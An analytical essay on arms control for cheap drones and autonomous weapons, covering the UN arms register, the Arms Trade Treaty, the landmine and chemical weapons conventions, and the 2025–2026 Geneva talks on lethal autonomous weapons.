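Other agreements cover transfers of conventional weapons in general. Since 1992, governments have voluntarily reported their exports and imports of seven types of heavy weapon to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The categories for combat aircraft and attack helicopters now include armed drones. Another category covers missiles with a range of at least 25 km and arguably includes the Shahed.

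Seller and buyer can both report the same transfer to the Register, which helps with verification because a mismatch shows that someone's figures are incomplete. But the Register mainly records international trade in whole weapons, so Ukraine could build 10 million drones from imported parts without any of them appearing as a transfer.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 uses largely the same categories, adds small arms, and legally requires members to assess the risks of an export and refuse it if they know the weapons would be used for grave war crimes. *The Paradox of Precision* (Lifshitz and Meents, 2020) points out that the treaty has no means of verification or punishment and binds only its members. China joined in 2020, but Russia and Iran have not, and the United States signed without ratifying.

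How much of this applies to drones is disputed. The Register lists armed drones, so International Policy Digest's *The New Arsenal of the Stateless* goes too far in claiming that drones are not conventional weapons by definition. The claim is more plausible for FPV drones, many of which fly less than 25 km and carry no separate weapon to fire or drop. The treaty also covers parts supplied in a form that lets the buyer assemble a listed weapon, which would probably include a crated Shahed kit but would not include a pallet of motors.

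Paddy Ginn, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, sees a deeper problem in existing rules' assumption that a weapon is a durable object with a fixed identity. A Kalashnikov rifle has a serial number on its receiver, the part that holds the rest together, so investigators can trace its owners across decades. A drone has no equivalent part, because its owner can replace the airframe, flight controller, radio and software one at a time, and may have bought each lawfully from a different supplier.

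Ginn proposes combining serial numbers with digital identifiers, software records, purchase histories and communications data. States would also make it a crime to remove or alter the identifiers, much as they already do with the markings on firearms. This could help the police, because a detective who found a drone without its identifiers could bring a charge without proving where it came from. Ginn cites gangs in Rio de Janeiro that drop bombs from drones, and an Italian prosecutor's warning in July 2026 that mafia groups were acquiring drones from Ukraine's black market.

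The scheme would do less to restrain armies. A state that builds its own drones controls the records and can install new software at any time. Parts often have serial numbers, but these usually lead to a distributor who sold thousands of them, and it may be impossible to trace them further. Tracing can reveal a smuggling route after the fact, but not how many drones a country has.

### A norm against arming groups

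Armed groups are a narrower target for export rules, since few governments openly defend giving them long-range weapons. International Policy Digest cites a count of 1,107 drone attacks by such groups between 2017 and 2023, which is about 158 a year if the count includes both end years (the article gives 184.5). Russia now launches about that many long-range drones at Ukraine every five nights, though an attack in the count may have involved several drones. Armed groups still carry out few enough attacks that a modest fall in supply could matter.

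Lifshitz and Meents, both officers in the Israeli army, propose banning the transfer of long-range precision weapons to non-state groups. They prefer a UN Security Council resolution because it would bind every country. Their model is Resolution 1540 of 2004, which bars states from helping such groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The new ban would cover complete weapons, certain components, manufacturing equipment and know-how, and states would have to report on how they were carrying it out. If the Council could not agree, a smaller number of states could start without it.

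They concede that the civilian uses of drones would make the ban hard to define, and suggest that it might be easier to start with guided missiles and rockets. Governments also disagree about which groups deserve support. The Syrian Democratic Forces were an important Western partner against the Islamic State, but Russia saw them very differently. A permanent member of the Security Council could veto any text that threatened its partners.

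The arms embargo on Yemen is a discouraging precedent. The Security Council prohibited weapons transfers to the Houthis in 2015, years before their attacks in the Red Sea, but Iran supplied them anyway. The embargo did give foreign navies a legal reason to seize shipments. A general norm might do the same elsewhere, and would spare diplomats from negotiating a new embargo for each war.

A ban on transfers would work best against groups that depend on a state, as the Houthis and Hezbollah do, because large weapons and foreign trainers leave evidence. It would barely affect groups like the Islamic State, which adapted commercial drones and needs no state sponsor. Lifshitz and Meents expect only partial success, but argue that a ban can still change behaviour by making a practice harder to justify. One of their examples is the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which are even cheaper than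 drones and easier to make.

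## Landmines and chemical weapons: bans on cheap weapons

Anti-personnel mines and poison gas are both cheap. The Moscow Times' Russian service reported in October 2026 that Finland plans to buy a million mines for about €100 million. At about €100, each mine costs roughly a quarter as much as a guided FPV drone. Chlorine, which Germany released over the trenches in 1915, is a bulk industrial chemical. Most governments have nevertheless given up both weapons. The treaties that ban them date from the 1990s. The mine ban has hardly any inspectors, while the chemical weapons ban includes inspections of ordinary factories.

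### A total ban with little inspection

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which are designed to explode when a person touches them or comes near. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer them under any circumstances, including war. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and 10 years to clear mined land, and they must report on both. Mines that only a vehicle sets off remain legal.

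Nobody routinely visits depots to check these reports. Members can ask one another for explanations through the UN and can vote to send a fact-finding mission, but campaigners do most of the checking. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the 27th annual edition of a survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, compares what governments declare with other public information. The campaign, a network active in more than 100 countries, stresses that its survey is not "a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime".

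Such light checking can work because the ban is total. Any anti-personnel mine newly laid by a member's army is a violation, so a deminer, doctor or journalist can discover a violation just by finding a mine. Under the CFE treaty, an inspector who found a tank had to work out whether it put the country over its limit. Checking is weaker for stored mines, because outsiders are unlikely to find them in a warehouse. The ban also lets members keep some mines for training, and 62 do.

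A dispute between Thailand and Cambodia, both members, shows the limits of this kind of evidence. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodian troops of laying mines that had maimed Thai soldiers on the border. Cambodia answered that the mines were old. A British mine expert judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. That undermines Cambodia's explanation, but a photograph of a mine can't show who buried it. Thailand asked for clarification through the UN, and in November 2026 the next edition of the survey still attributed the mines to "unconfirmed actors".

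### Stockpiles and casualties

Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 94 members have finished destroying their stockpiles, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines, in 2008 and 2010, and still have stocks. Clearing land has gone more slowly. Of the 32 members that still have mined land to clear by a deadline, 26 have been working on it for at least 20 years. In 2025, 163 square kilometres were cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines were destroyed, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). At that rate, destroying as many mines as Finland plans to buy would take almost nine years.

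Recorded casualties fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013 but have since risen, reaching 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured in 2025.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the 2025 figure to new use, production and acquisition of mines, but these explain only part of it. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria, where civilians have been returning to land mined during the civil war. These two countries, which haven't joined the treaty, account for half the total. The figures also include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty doesn't cover.

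Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines are a better test of the ban, and they tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011. Improvised mines, which armed groups can make without a factory, caused 2,077 casualties in 2024.

Many of the largest military powers never joined the treaty, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and both Koreas.

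### Five of Russia's neighbours leave

On March 18, 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced similar plans on April 1. He said Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for changes in its security.

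| Country | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

Lebanon has joined in the meantime, so the treaty now has 162 members.

The decision to leave went against what several of these countries' own armed forces had said. In January 2024 Latvia's forces advised against leaving. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines do little to stop mechanised infantry, that somebody has to watch a minefield day and night, and that more modern weapons could do the same job. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024, three months before the joint statement, that there was no current need to withdraw. Finland's forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard mines as critical. These countries seem to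 have left to keep their options open rather than because they had found a task that only mines could do. However, commanders can change their minds, and a government may want mines as insurance even if its army can manage without them.

They have moved quickly towards production. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Finland is restarting domestic manufacture, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland together plan to make millions of mines. Less than six months before its announcement, Finland had joined the other Nordic countries in urging every state to sign up to the ban.

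The treaty's exit rule may have encouraged them to leave early. Withdrawal takes six months, and a country at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. The rule is meant to hold members to the ban when they are most tempted to break it, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to withdraw before a war starts.

### Ukraine's "suspension"

Ukraine could not withdraw from the mine ban treaty because it was already at war. Instead, it notified the UN on July 18, 2025, that it was suspending the treaty. Under a draft law, the suspension would last until the war with Russia ended. Russia has never joined the treaty and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022.

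The draft law relied on a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that lets a state suspend some treaties after a "fundamental change of circumstances". According to the draft, Ukraine had joined the mine ban in reliance on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that the Vienna Convention's rule does not apply during armed conflict, but the article it cites only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty. The campaign's stronger argument is that the Mine Ban Treaty allows no reservations and forbids mines "under any circumstances", so its members agreed to be bound by it in wartime.

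The legal argument has had little practical effect. The United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024. The 2025 survey reported increasing signs that Ukraine was using mines, and the 2026 edition found that it had used them. The treaty provides no automatic penalty, and few members would want to punish a country that Russia had invaded. At least 22 members expressed concern about the five withdrawals, though the campaign called the overall public reaction "relatively muted".

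### How inspectors check a chemical industry

A government that gives up mines can close the factories that make them, but it can't close its chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, therefore defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or farming, and holds it in types and amounts that fit that use. This definition covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, but purpose is hard for inspectors to verify. For routine checks, the convention also lists chemicals in three schedules and sets quantities above which a plant must be declared and can be inspected.

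| Group | Example | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no use except as weapons | Sarin | Nearly all production | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2: modest civilian use | Thiodiglycol, found in inks and used to make mustard gas | 1 tonne a year for most | 10 tonnes a year for most |
| Schedule 3: large civilian use | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
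| Other organic chemicals | No list of names | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 for some types | 200 tonnes a year |

A country may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as testing gas masks. In the other schedules, thresholds are higher for chemicals with more civilian demand, so inspectors can ignore small users and concentrate on plants that could supply an arsenal.

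The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They give two to five days' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 or 3 plant, compare its records with its declaration, and can take samples. They can set their instruments to report only chemicals on an agreed list, which keeps a company's recipes secret. This partly solves Coe and Vaynman's problem of how to reveal compliance without revealing everything else.

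The number of sites is less of an obstacle to inspecting chemical plants than drone workshops. Suppose five of 5,000 declared plants are breaking the rules and inspectors make 240 visits a year, close to the OPCW's usual number. If they choose plants at random, they have a 22 percent chance of visiting at least one violator in a year and a 91 percent chance over 10 years. In practice, they visit riskier plants more often. Chemicals also leave residues on pipes and filters that can reveal what a plant made earlier, whereas a drone workshop may have no evidence left once it has shipped its drones.

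Routine visits don't cover plants that a government has failed to declare. Any member that suspects such a plant can demand a challenge inspection almost anywhere on another member's territory. The host can't refuse, as it could under the CFE treaty, although it can restrict access to sensitive areas. Only the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. In almost 30 years, no member has ever demanded one. An accuser might have to expose its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors found nothing, the suspect would look innocent and could demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may still deter some governments, but it must deter them less each time a serious suspicion passes without one.

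### The record, and Syria

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, more than 11 years after the final deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few countries outside it.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away for destruction. But inspectors could only verify the destruction of what Syria had declared, and they kept finding gaps in its declaration. Chemical attacks resumed within months. Most of the attacks the OPCW confirmed involved chlorine, which is not on the convention's schedules of controlled chemicals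 because water treatment and many industries depend on it. Syria also still had sarin, which its air force used on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing more than 80 people.

A joint UN and OPCW team later compared the Khan Shaykhun sarin with samples that inspectors had kept when they removed Syria's declared stockpile. It found that the attackers had very probably made the sarin with an ingredient from that stockpile. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in November 2017. The convention's members then voted, over Russian objections, to let the OPCW itself name those responsible for chemical attacks. In January 2023 its investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

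That finding came almost five years after the attack. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this did not bring down the government or lead to any trials. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in. The OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been connected with the chemical programme, compared with the 26 that Assad's government had declared.

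The convention is also under strain in Ukraine, where cheap drones have given armies a new way to deliver gas. Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping tear gas grenades into trenches to drive soldiers into the open. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas, but did not say who had used it.

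### Why some bans last

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, looked for patterns in attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient rules against poison to modern treaties. They count an attempt as successful if it restrains what states do, even if some states cheat. In their account, states' desire for a limit depends on the weapon's military value and how horrible people think it is. To work, the limit also needs a clear line between what is allowed and forbidden, a manageable number of parties, and some way to see whether others are complying. States must also be able to comply in practice. Limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities failed partly because commanders found them unworkable once a war had begun.

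The table applies the five main criteria to the two bans, to cheap drones in general, and to autonomous weapons aimed at people, which some governments want to prohibit.

| Criterion | Anti-personnel mines | Chemical weapons | Cheap drones | Autonomous weapons aimed at people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Moderate | Moderate | Very high | Unproven, but potentially high |
| Perceived horror | High | Very high | Low | High for many people |
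| Clear line | Mostly | Yes, except for common chemicals | No | In words, but not in hardware |
| Parties needed | Many | Many | Many, plus armed groups | Few now, many later |
| Ability to verify | Good after use, poor in storage | Good at declared plants | Poor for small drones | Very poor |

Scharre and Lamberth observe that a complete ban usually lasts longer than a rule that permits a weapon in some circumstances, because soldiers under pressure stretch the exceptions. The mine ban has complicated definitions, but its central rule is easy to state. An acceptable rule for drones would be harder to state. A ban on all drones would be as clear as the ban on gas, but no army would accept it, and a ban on drones above a certain speed or size would encourage makers to design around the limit.

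The military value of cheap drones would also make them harder to ban. Ukraine depends on them to hold its front line. They would be hard to stigmatise too, because a grenade dropped from a drone injures people in much the same way as one thrown by a soldier. Poison, by contrast, had been taboo for centuries before anyone drafted the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has a better chance, partly because the Mine Ban Treaty is a precedent. A mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, since a soldier chooses where to put it but nobody chooses whom it kills. The treaty would arguably already ban a drone that landed on a path and lay there until a passer-by set it off. Scharre and Lamberth find that successful bans often build on earlier ones, as the 2008 ban on cluster munitions probably built on the mine ban.

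A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could also leave armies a substitute, such as autonomous attacks on vehicles, just as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers allows lasers that dazzle soldiers without permanent harm. But allowing attacks on vehicles would make the ban harder to verify. An examiner can often tell from a mine's fuse whether a footstep would set it off, while a drone that recognises trucks might need only a software update to recognise people.

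### Do bans last only on weapons that states can do without?

Sceptics can accept all of this and still argue that governments gave up mines and gas because they had better weapons, and would never do the same with drones. Scharre and Lamberth concede much of this argument. They call military value the most important factor in whether states want a ban, and note that nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but their owners have kept them because they are uniquely effective. Ukraine's behaviour also fits the sceptics' argument. As far as anyone could show, it kept its promise not to use mines until it faced an invasion in which they were useful.

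Gas is one exception to this pattern. It has military value even when it kills nobody, because it forces soldiers to wear masks in which they breathe, see and shoot badly. Yet most armies have not used it. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to its reputation and to the fear of retaliation, and the second reason has often mattered more. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas but did not use it against enemies who could respond with gas of their own, and Assad used it on people who had none. Fear of retaliation works best before either side has started using a weapon, and it has not stopped Russia and Ukraine from attacking each other with drones every night.

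Campaigners reply that stigma has restrained even governments that never joined the mine ban, and there is some evidence for this. The 2025 survey identified new use by only four of the 31 governments then outside the treaty: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. It lists 12 non-members as producers, but only four of those appeared to be actively making or developing mines. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and kept to that policy for 32 years without joining the treaty.

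Each of these facts has another possible explanation. Most of the other 27 governments were not fighting a major war, so they had little reason to lay mines. The American moratorium began five years before the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused it, though the same public revulsion may have led to both. The United States also set the moratorium aside when an ally needed the weapon.

UN votes are even weaker evidence. In December 2024, 173 countries voted for the annual resolution supporting the mine ban, including at least nine that were not members of the treaty at the time. One of these was Singapore, which said in the same debate that a blanket ban might be counterproductive. All five countries that later withdrew from the treaty had regularly voted for the resolution.

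Stigma therefore seems to reduce casual use, sales and production, but not to restrain governments that think their survival is at stake. It could still save many lives, since most conflicts are not wars of survival, though it would offer little protection in a war between Russia and NATO, which the withdrawing states fear.

But their withdrawals also count against the sceptics' theory. If the Latvian and Estonian commanders were right, these states abandoned a ban on a weapon they did not need. Low military value is therefore not enough to sustain a ban either. Governments must also believe that other states will comply, and Russia had never agreed to the ban.

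An army gives up less by renouncing autonomous weapons before it has built its tactics around them, but the drafters of an early ban have to guess how the technology will develop. Scharre and Lamberth think early bans work better when they are based on what a weapon is meant to do, as the ban on blinding lasers is, than on technical details that may soon change. A ban on drones meant to hunt people would follow that advice. It would still apply if a maker fitted a new engine, but a verifier would have to establish what the software was for.

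## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, governments have discussed banning some autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted the convention in October 1980, and it took effect in December 1983 (Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). It now has 128 parties, which can add protocols on particular weapons. The five existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Each state chooses which protocols to join. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

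The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and informal talks began the next year. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019 states agreed on guiding principles affirming that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. A review conference in 2021 failed to agree on a ban. Kahn (2021) names the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the ban's opponents in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to write "elements of an instrument" but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report in September 2026.

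### Prohibit some, restrict the rest

Most supporters of new rules want an instrument that would prohibit the most dangerous autonomous weapons and restrict the others by target, duration, area and human supervision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that in almost any realistic battle, an autonomous weapon aimed at people would risk killing civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

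The group worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how wars are fought. It also prohibits using autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects. The draft lists measures that states "should" take with all other autonomous weapons.

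| Subject | Measure in the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Targets | Use the weapon only against military objects |
| Duration, area and number of attacks | Limit them enough for users to anticipate and control the effects |
| Human supervision | Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations |
| Changes during a mission | Stop the weapon from significantly altering its own instructions |
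| Shutdown | Make sure that people can switch it off in time, or that it disables itself |

The draft sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum number of minutes or square kilometres, and does not cap how many autonomous weapons a state may own. Its rules concern design and use, so an army with a million drones could follow all of them.

The group weakened the text before adopting it. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final report keeps a requirement for human control and judgement, but omits references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The ICRC had already complained in August that the draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets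 that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and did not prohibit weapons aimed at people.

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair interpreted the definition as depending on what a weapon can do, whatever its maker designed it for. On this reading, a weapon is still covered if a person chooses only a category of targets, such as tanks, and the software picks among them, but not if the person chooses the specific target or a specific group, such as one particular formation.

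The definition does not depend on how advanced the software is, so a cheap drone with crude software can count as autonomous just as an expensive missile can. The United States had argued against technical thresholds because they would go out of date.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, with the group's report as its starting point. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. A year later, Human Rights Watch put the number at 76, including 70 parties to the convention.

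Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its latest count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service JURIST describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, so firm support may have been smaller. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a binding protocol.

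The first day stalled when Russia raised a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. The main negotiations took place behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate shrank:

- Early in the week: negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
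- Friday afternoon: negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
- Saturday, about 2:00 a.m.: "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- Saturday, by 3:30 a.m.: "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Russia's chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would let him accept "negotiations" of any kind. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text during the week, but he reports only Russian objections in the final hours.

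The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward". The mandate no longer mentions prohibitions, but according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, Thöni said the work would establish which weapons the law should ban and which it should regulate. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

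The loss of the word "negotiate" probably matters less than the consensus rule. Even the version under discussion at 2:00 a.m. would have let Russia or the United States block the result in 2028. The new mandate also covers an instrument itself, whereas the previous one covered only elements of one. But supporters of a treaty have lost the commitment to a binding outcome, and opponents can now spend two years arguing about legal form as well as content.

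### Does existing law suffice?

Russia gave its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, which the United Nations recorded in *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control.

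The United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty. Its delegate wanted to clarify how existing law applies, and proposed specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India warned against stigmatising a new technology or impeding research, and pointed out that states face different threats. Türkiye opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. China was less specific, but supported developing rules within the convention and a mandate that everyone could accept.

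Austria replied that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disagreements. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. France said it could support a negotiating mandate but would work with other states on one that everyone could accept.

Russia is right that existing law covers much of what the draft prohibits. An army may not use an indiscriminate weapon, whether a person or a computer picks the target, so the prohibition mostly repeats an existing rule. But existing law does not ban autonomous weapons aimed at people or limit how long a weapon may search. Lawyers also disagree about when an attacker has to check a target that software will choose. That disagreement supports Austria's case for clearer rules, although states could write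 them without a treaty, as the United States prefers.

Russia's argument that autonomous weapons would reduce harm needs evidence from actual use, and there is very little. In the best-documented attack, on Zaporizhzhia in July, a Russian drone apparently missed its target and killed three civilians. One attack can't show how such weapons perform on average, but this one doesn't support Russia's argument.

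### Three drones under the draft

The table applies the group's September definition and the December draft's restrictions to three drones that an army might use against vehicles.

| Drone | Autonomous under the definition? | Lawful? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted FPV drone | No | Yes, if the pilot attacks a lawful target with proper care | Very little |
| FPV drone with automated terminal guidance | Probably not, because the pilot chooses the vehicle | Yes, on the same conditions | Its status if it can also search by itself, or if it switches to another vehicle |
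| Drone that searches an area for vehicles | Yes | Depends on the vehicles, the area and the software | How much human control is enough |

With a piloted drone, a person carries out every step, so the ordinary law of war applies and the draft adds nothing to it. Software that highlights objects on the pilot's screen would not change this. *What are LAWS?*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), treats such software as assistance to a human operator.

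The pilot of a drone with terminal guidance locks on to a particular vehicle, and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) gives the similar example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at an identified tank, but autonomous when the operator sends it to find one.

The chair's interpretation makes that distinction harder to apply. If the definition depends on capability, a drone that can also search would count as autonomous even when its pilot was using it only for terminal guidance. But if the pilot's choice of a specific target takes the drone outside the definition, the same drone would be covered on some flights and not on others. An army would want to know which reading applies before installing a search mode on all its drones.

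Smoke could also hide the vehicle, and the software could lock on to a similar one nearby. The pilot chose the first vehicle, but the software has arguably chosen the second. The draft's requirement for a timely shutdown would not help if the drone counted as non-autonomous. Existing law requires attackers to call off an attack when they learn that the target is civilian, but they can't do so once the link has failed.

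With a searching drone, an operator chooses a type of vehicle and an area, and the software finds a vehicle of that type and attacks it. The drone clearly meets the definition, but the draft does not ban it outright. It would probably be lawful to use the drone against tanks in a stretch of front that civilians have left, but almost certainly unlawful to use it to attack any vehicle on a road that civilians still use.

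The area matters because even good software makes mistakes, and the share of its targets that are civilian depends on which vehicles are there. Suppose it recognises 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly classifies 5 percent of civilian ones as military. In an area with 95 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, about 0.3 percent of the vehicles it identifies as targets will be civilian. With the same software in an area with 10 military vehicles and 90 civilian ones, the share rises to about 32 percent.

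The ICRC would limit the drone to attacking vehicles that are military by nature. A tank is a military target wherever it is, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. The rule would let the drone hunt tanks but not the civilian vans and trucks that armies also use for supplies. An army might find this a serious restriction, since supply vehicles are among the most useful targets for a searching drone.

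Legal experts also disagree about what the operator must know at launch. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, argues that an operator can't complete this check before launch. The operator can decide that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but only the drone can later identify whether a particular object is a launcher or a civilian vehicle.

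The ICRC holds that operators must be satisfied at launch that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful. Sari objects that nobody can verify a target the weapon has not yet found. If only people may make this judgement, and must make it before launch, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which is not the ICRC's position. But the ICRC could reply that tight limits on where the weapon may operate and what it may strike let an operator rule out unlawful strikes without seeing each target.

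Sari suggests three ways to deal with the problem. The drone could request human approval before attacking, which slows it down and requires a radio link that jammers can break. It could assess the expected harm to civilians itself, which current systems can't do well enough. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detected a risk to civilians. The last option is the least technically demanding, but it would still be hard for a cheap drone. The software on Ukrainian drones reportedly can't tell soldiers from civilians, so it couldn't reliably detect when to break off.

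### Verification, cheapness and armed groups

The December draft relies on the states that own the weapons to check their own compliance. They would review the legality of new weapons, test them, and investigate possible violations through their own "internal mechanisms". The draft encourages them to share their methods of legal review, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. It does not provide for foreign inspectors or exchanges of data on weapons holdings.

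Some governments thought even this went too far. The group's final report dropped a traceability requirement that could have helped investigators reconstruct an attack. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Its position is understandable for a major drone exporter, but source code is the best evidence of whether software can choose a target.

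The draft does not mention price and was not written with cheap mass in mind. For example, it suggests limiting the number of attacks an autonomous weapon can make without human intervention. This could restrain a reusable aircraft with many missiles, but a one-way drone can attack only once. A thousand of them could each obey a limit of one attack and together destroy a thousand vehicles. The draft describes the limit as a way to restrict the "scale of the operation", so states could apply it to the whole group of drones. But it does not explain whether a thousand drones launched by several units on the same morning form one operation or many.

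Armed groups in a war must obey humanitarian law too, and the draft would require states to suppress violations on their territory. It would also bar states from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records why the chair removed this paragraph in September. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had.

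Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. Armenia asked for future work on transfers and on weapons that end up with the wrong user. The ICRC warned that armed groups, criminals and terrorists might obtain autonomous weapons designed to attack people.

### Routes around a veto

One alternative within the convention is Article 8, which Panama suggested exploring. It allows a majority of the parties to call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September are a majority of the 128. But Article 8 requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus. Opponents would therefore argue that they still had a veto.

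The UN General Assembly does not require consensus, and all UN members belong to it. According to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, a report by the UN Secretary-General described it as the most inclusive body for dealing with autonomous weapons. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the final negotiating conference, and a few days later the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3.

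The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty by majority vote, but it can't make states join. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia both voted against a resolution that only arranged further discussion of military AI. The United States feared that it would lead towards global governance of the technology. Both countries would be even less likely to accept a treaty that the Assembly had adopted over their objections.

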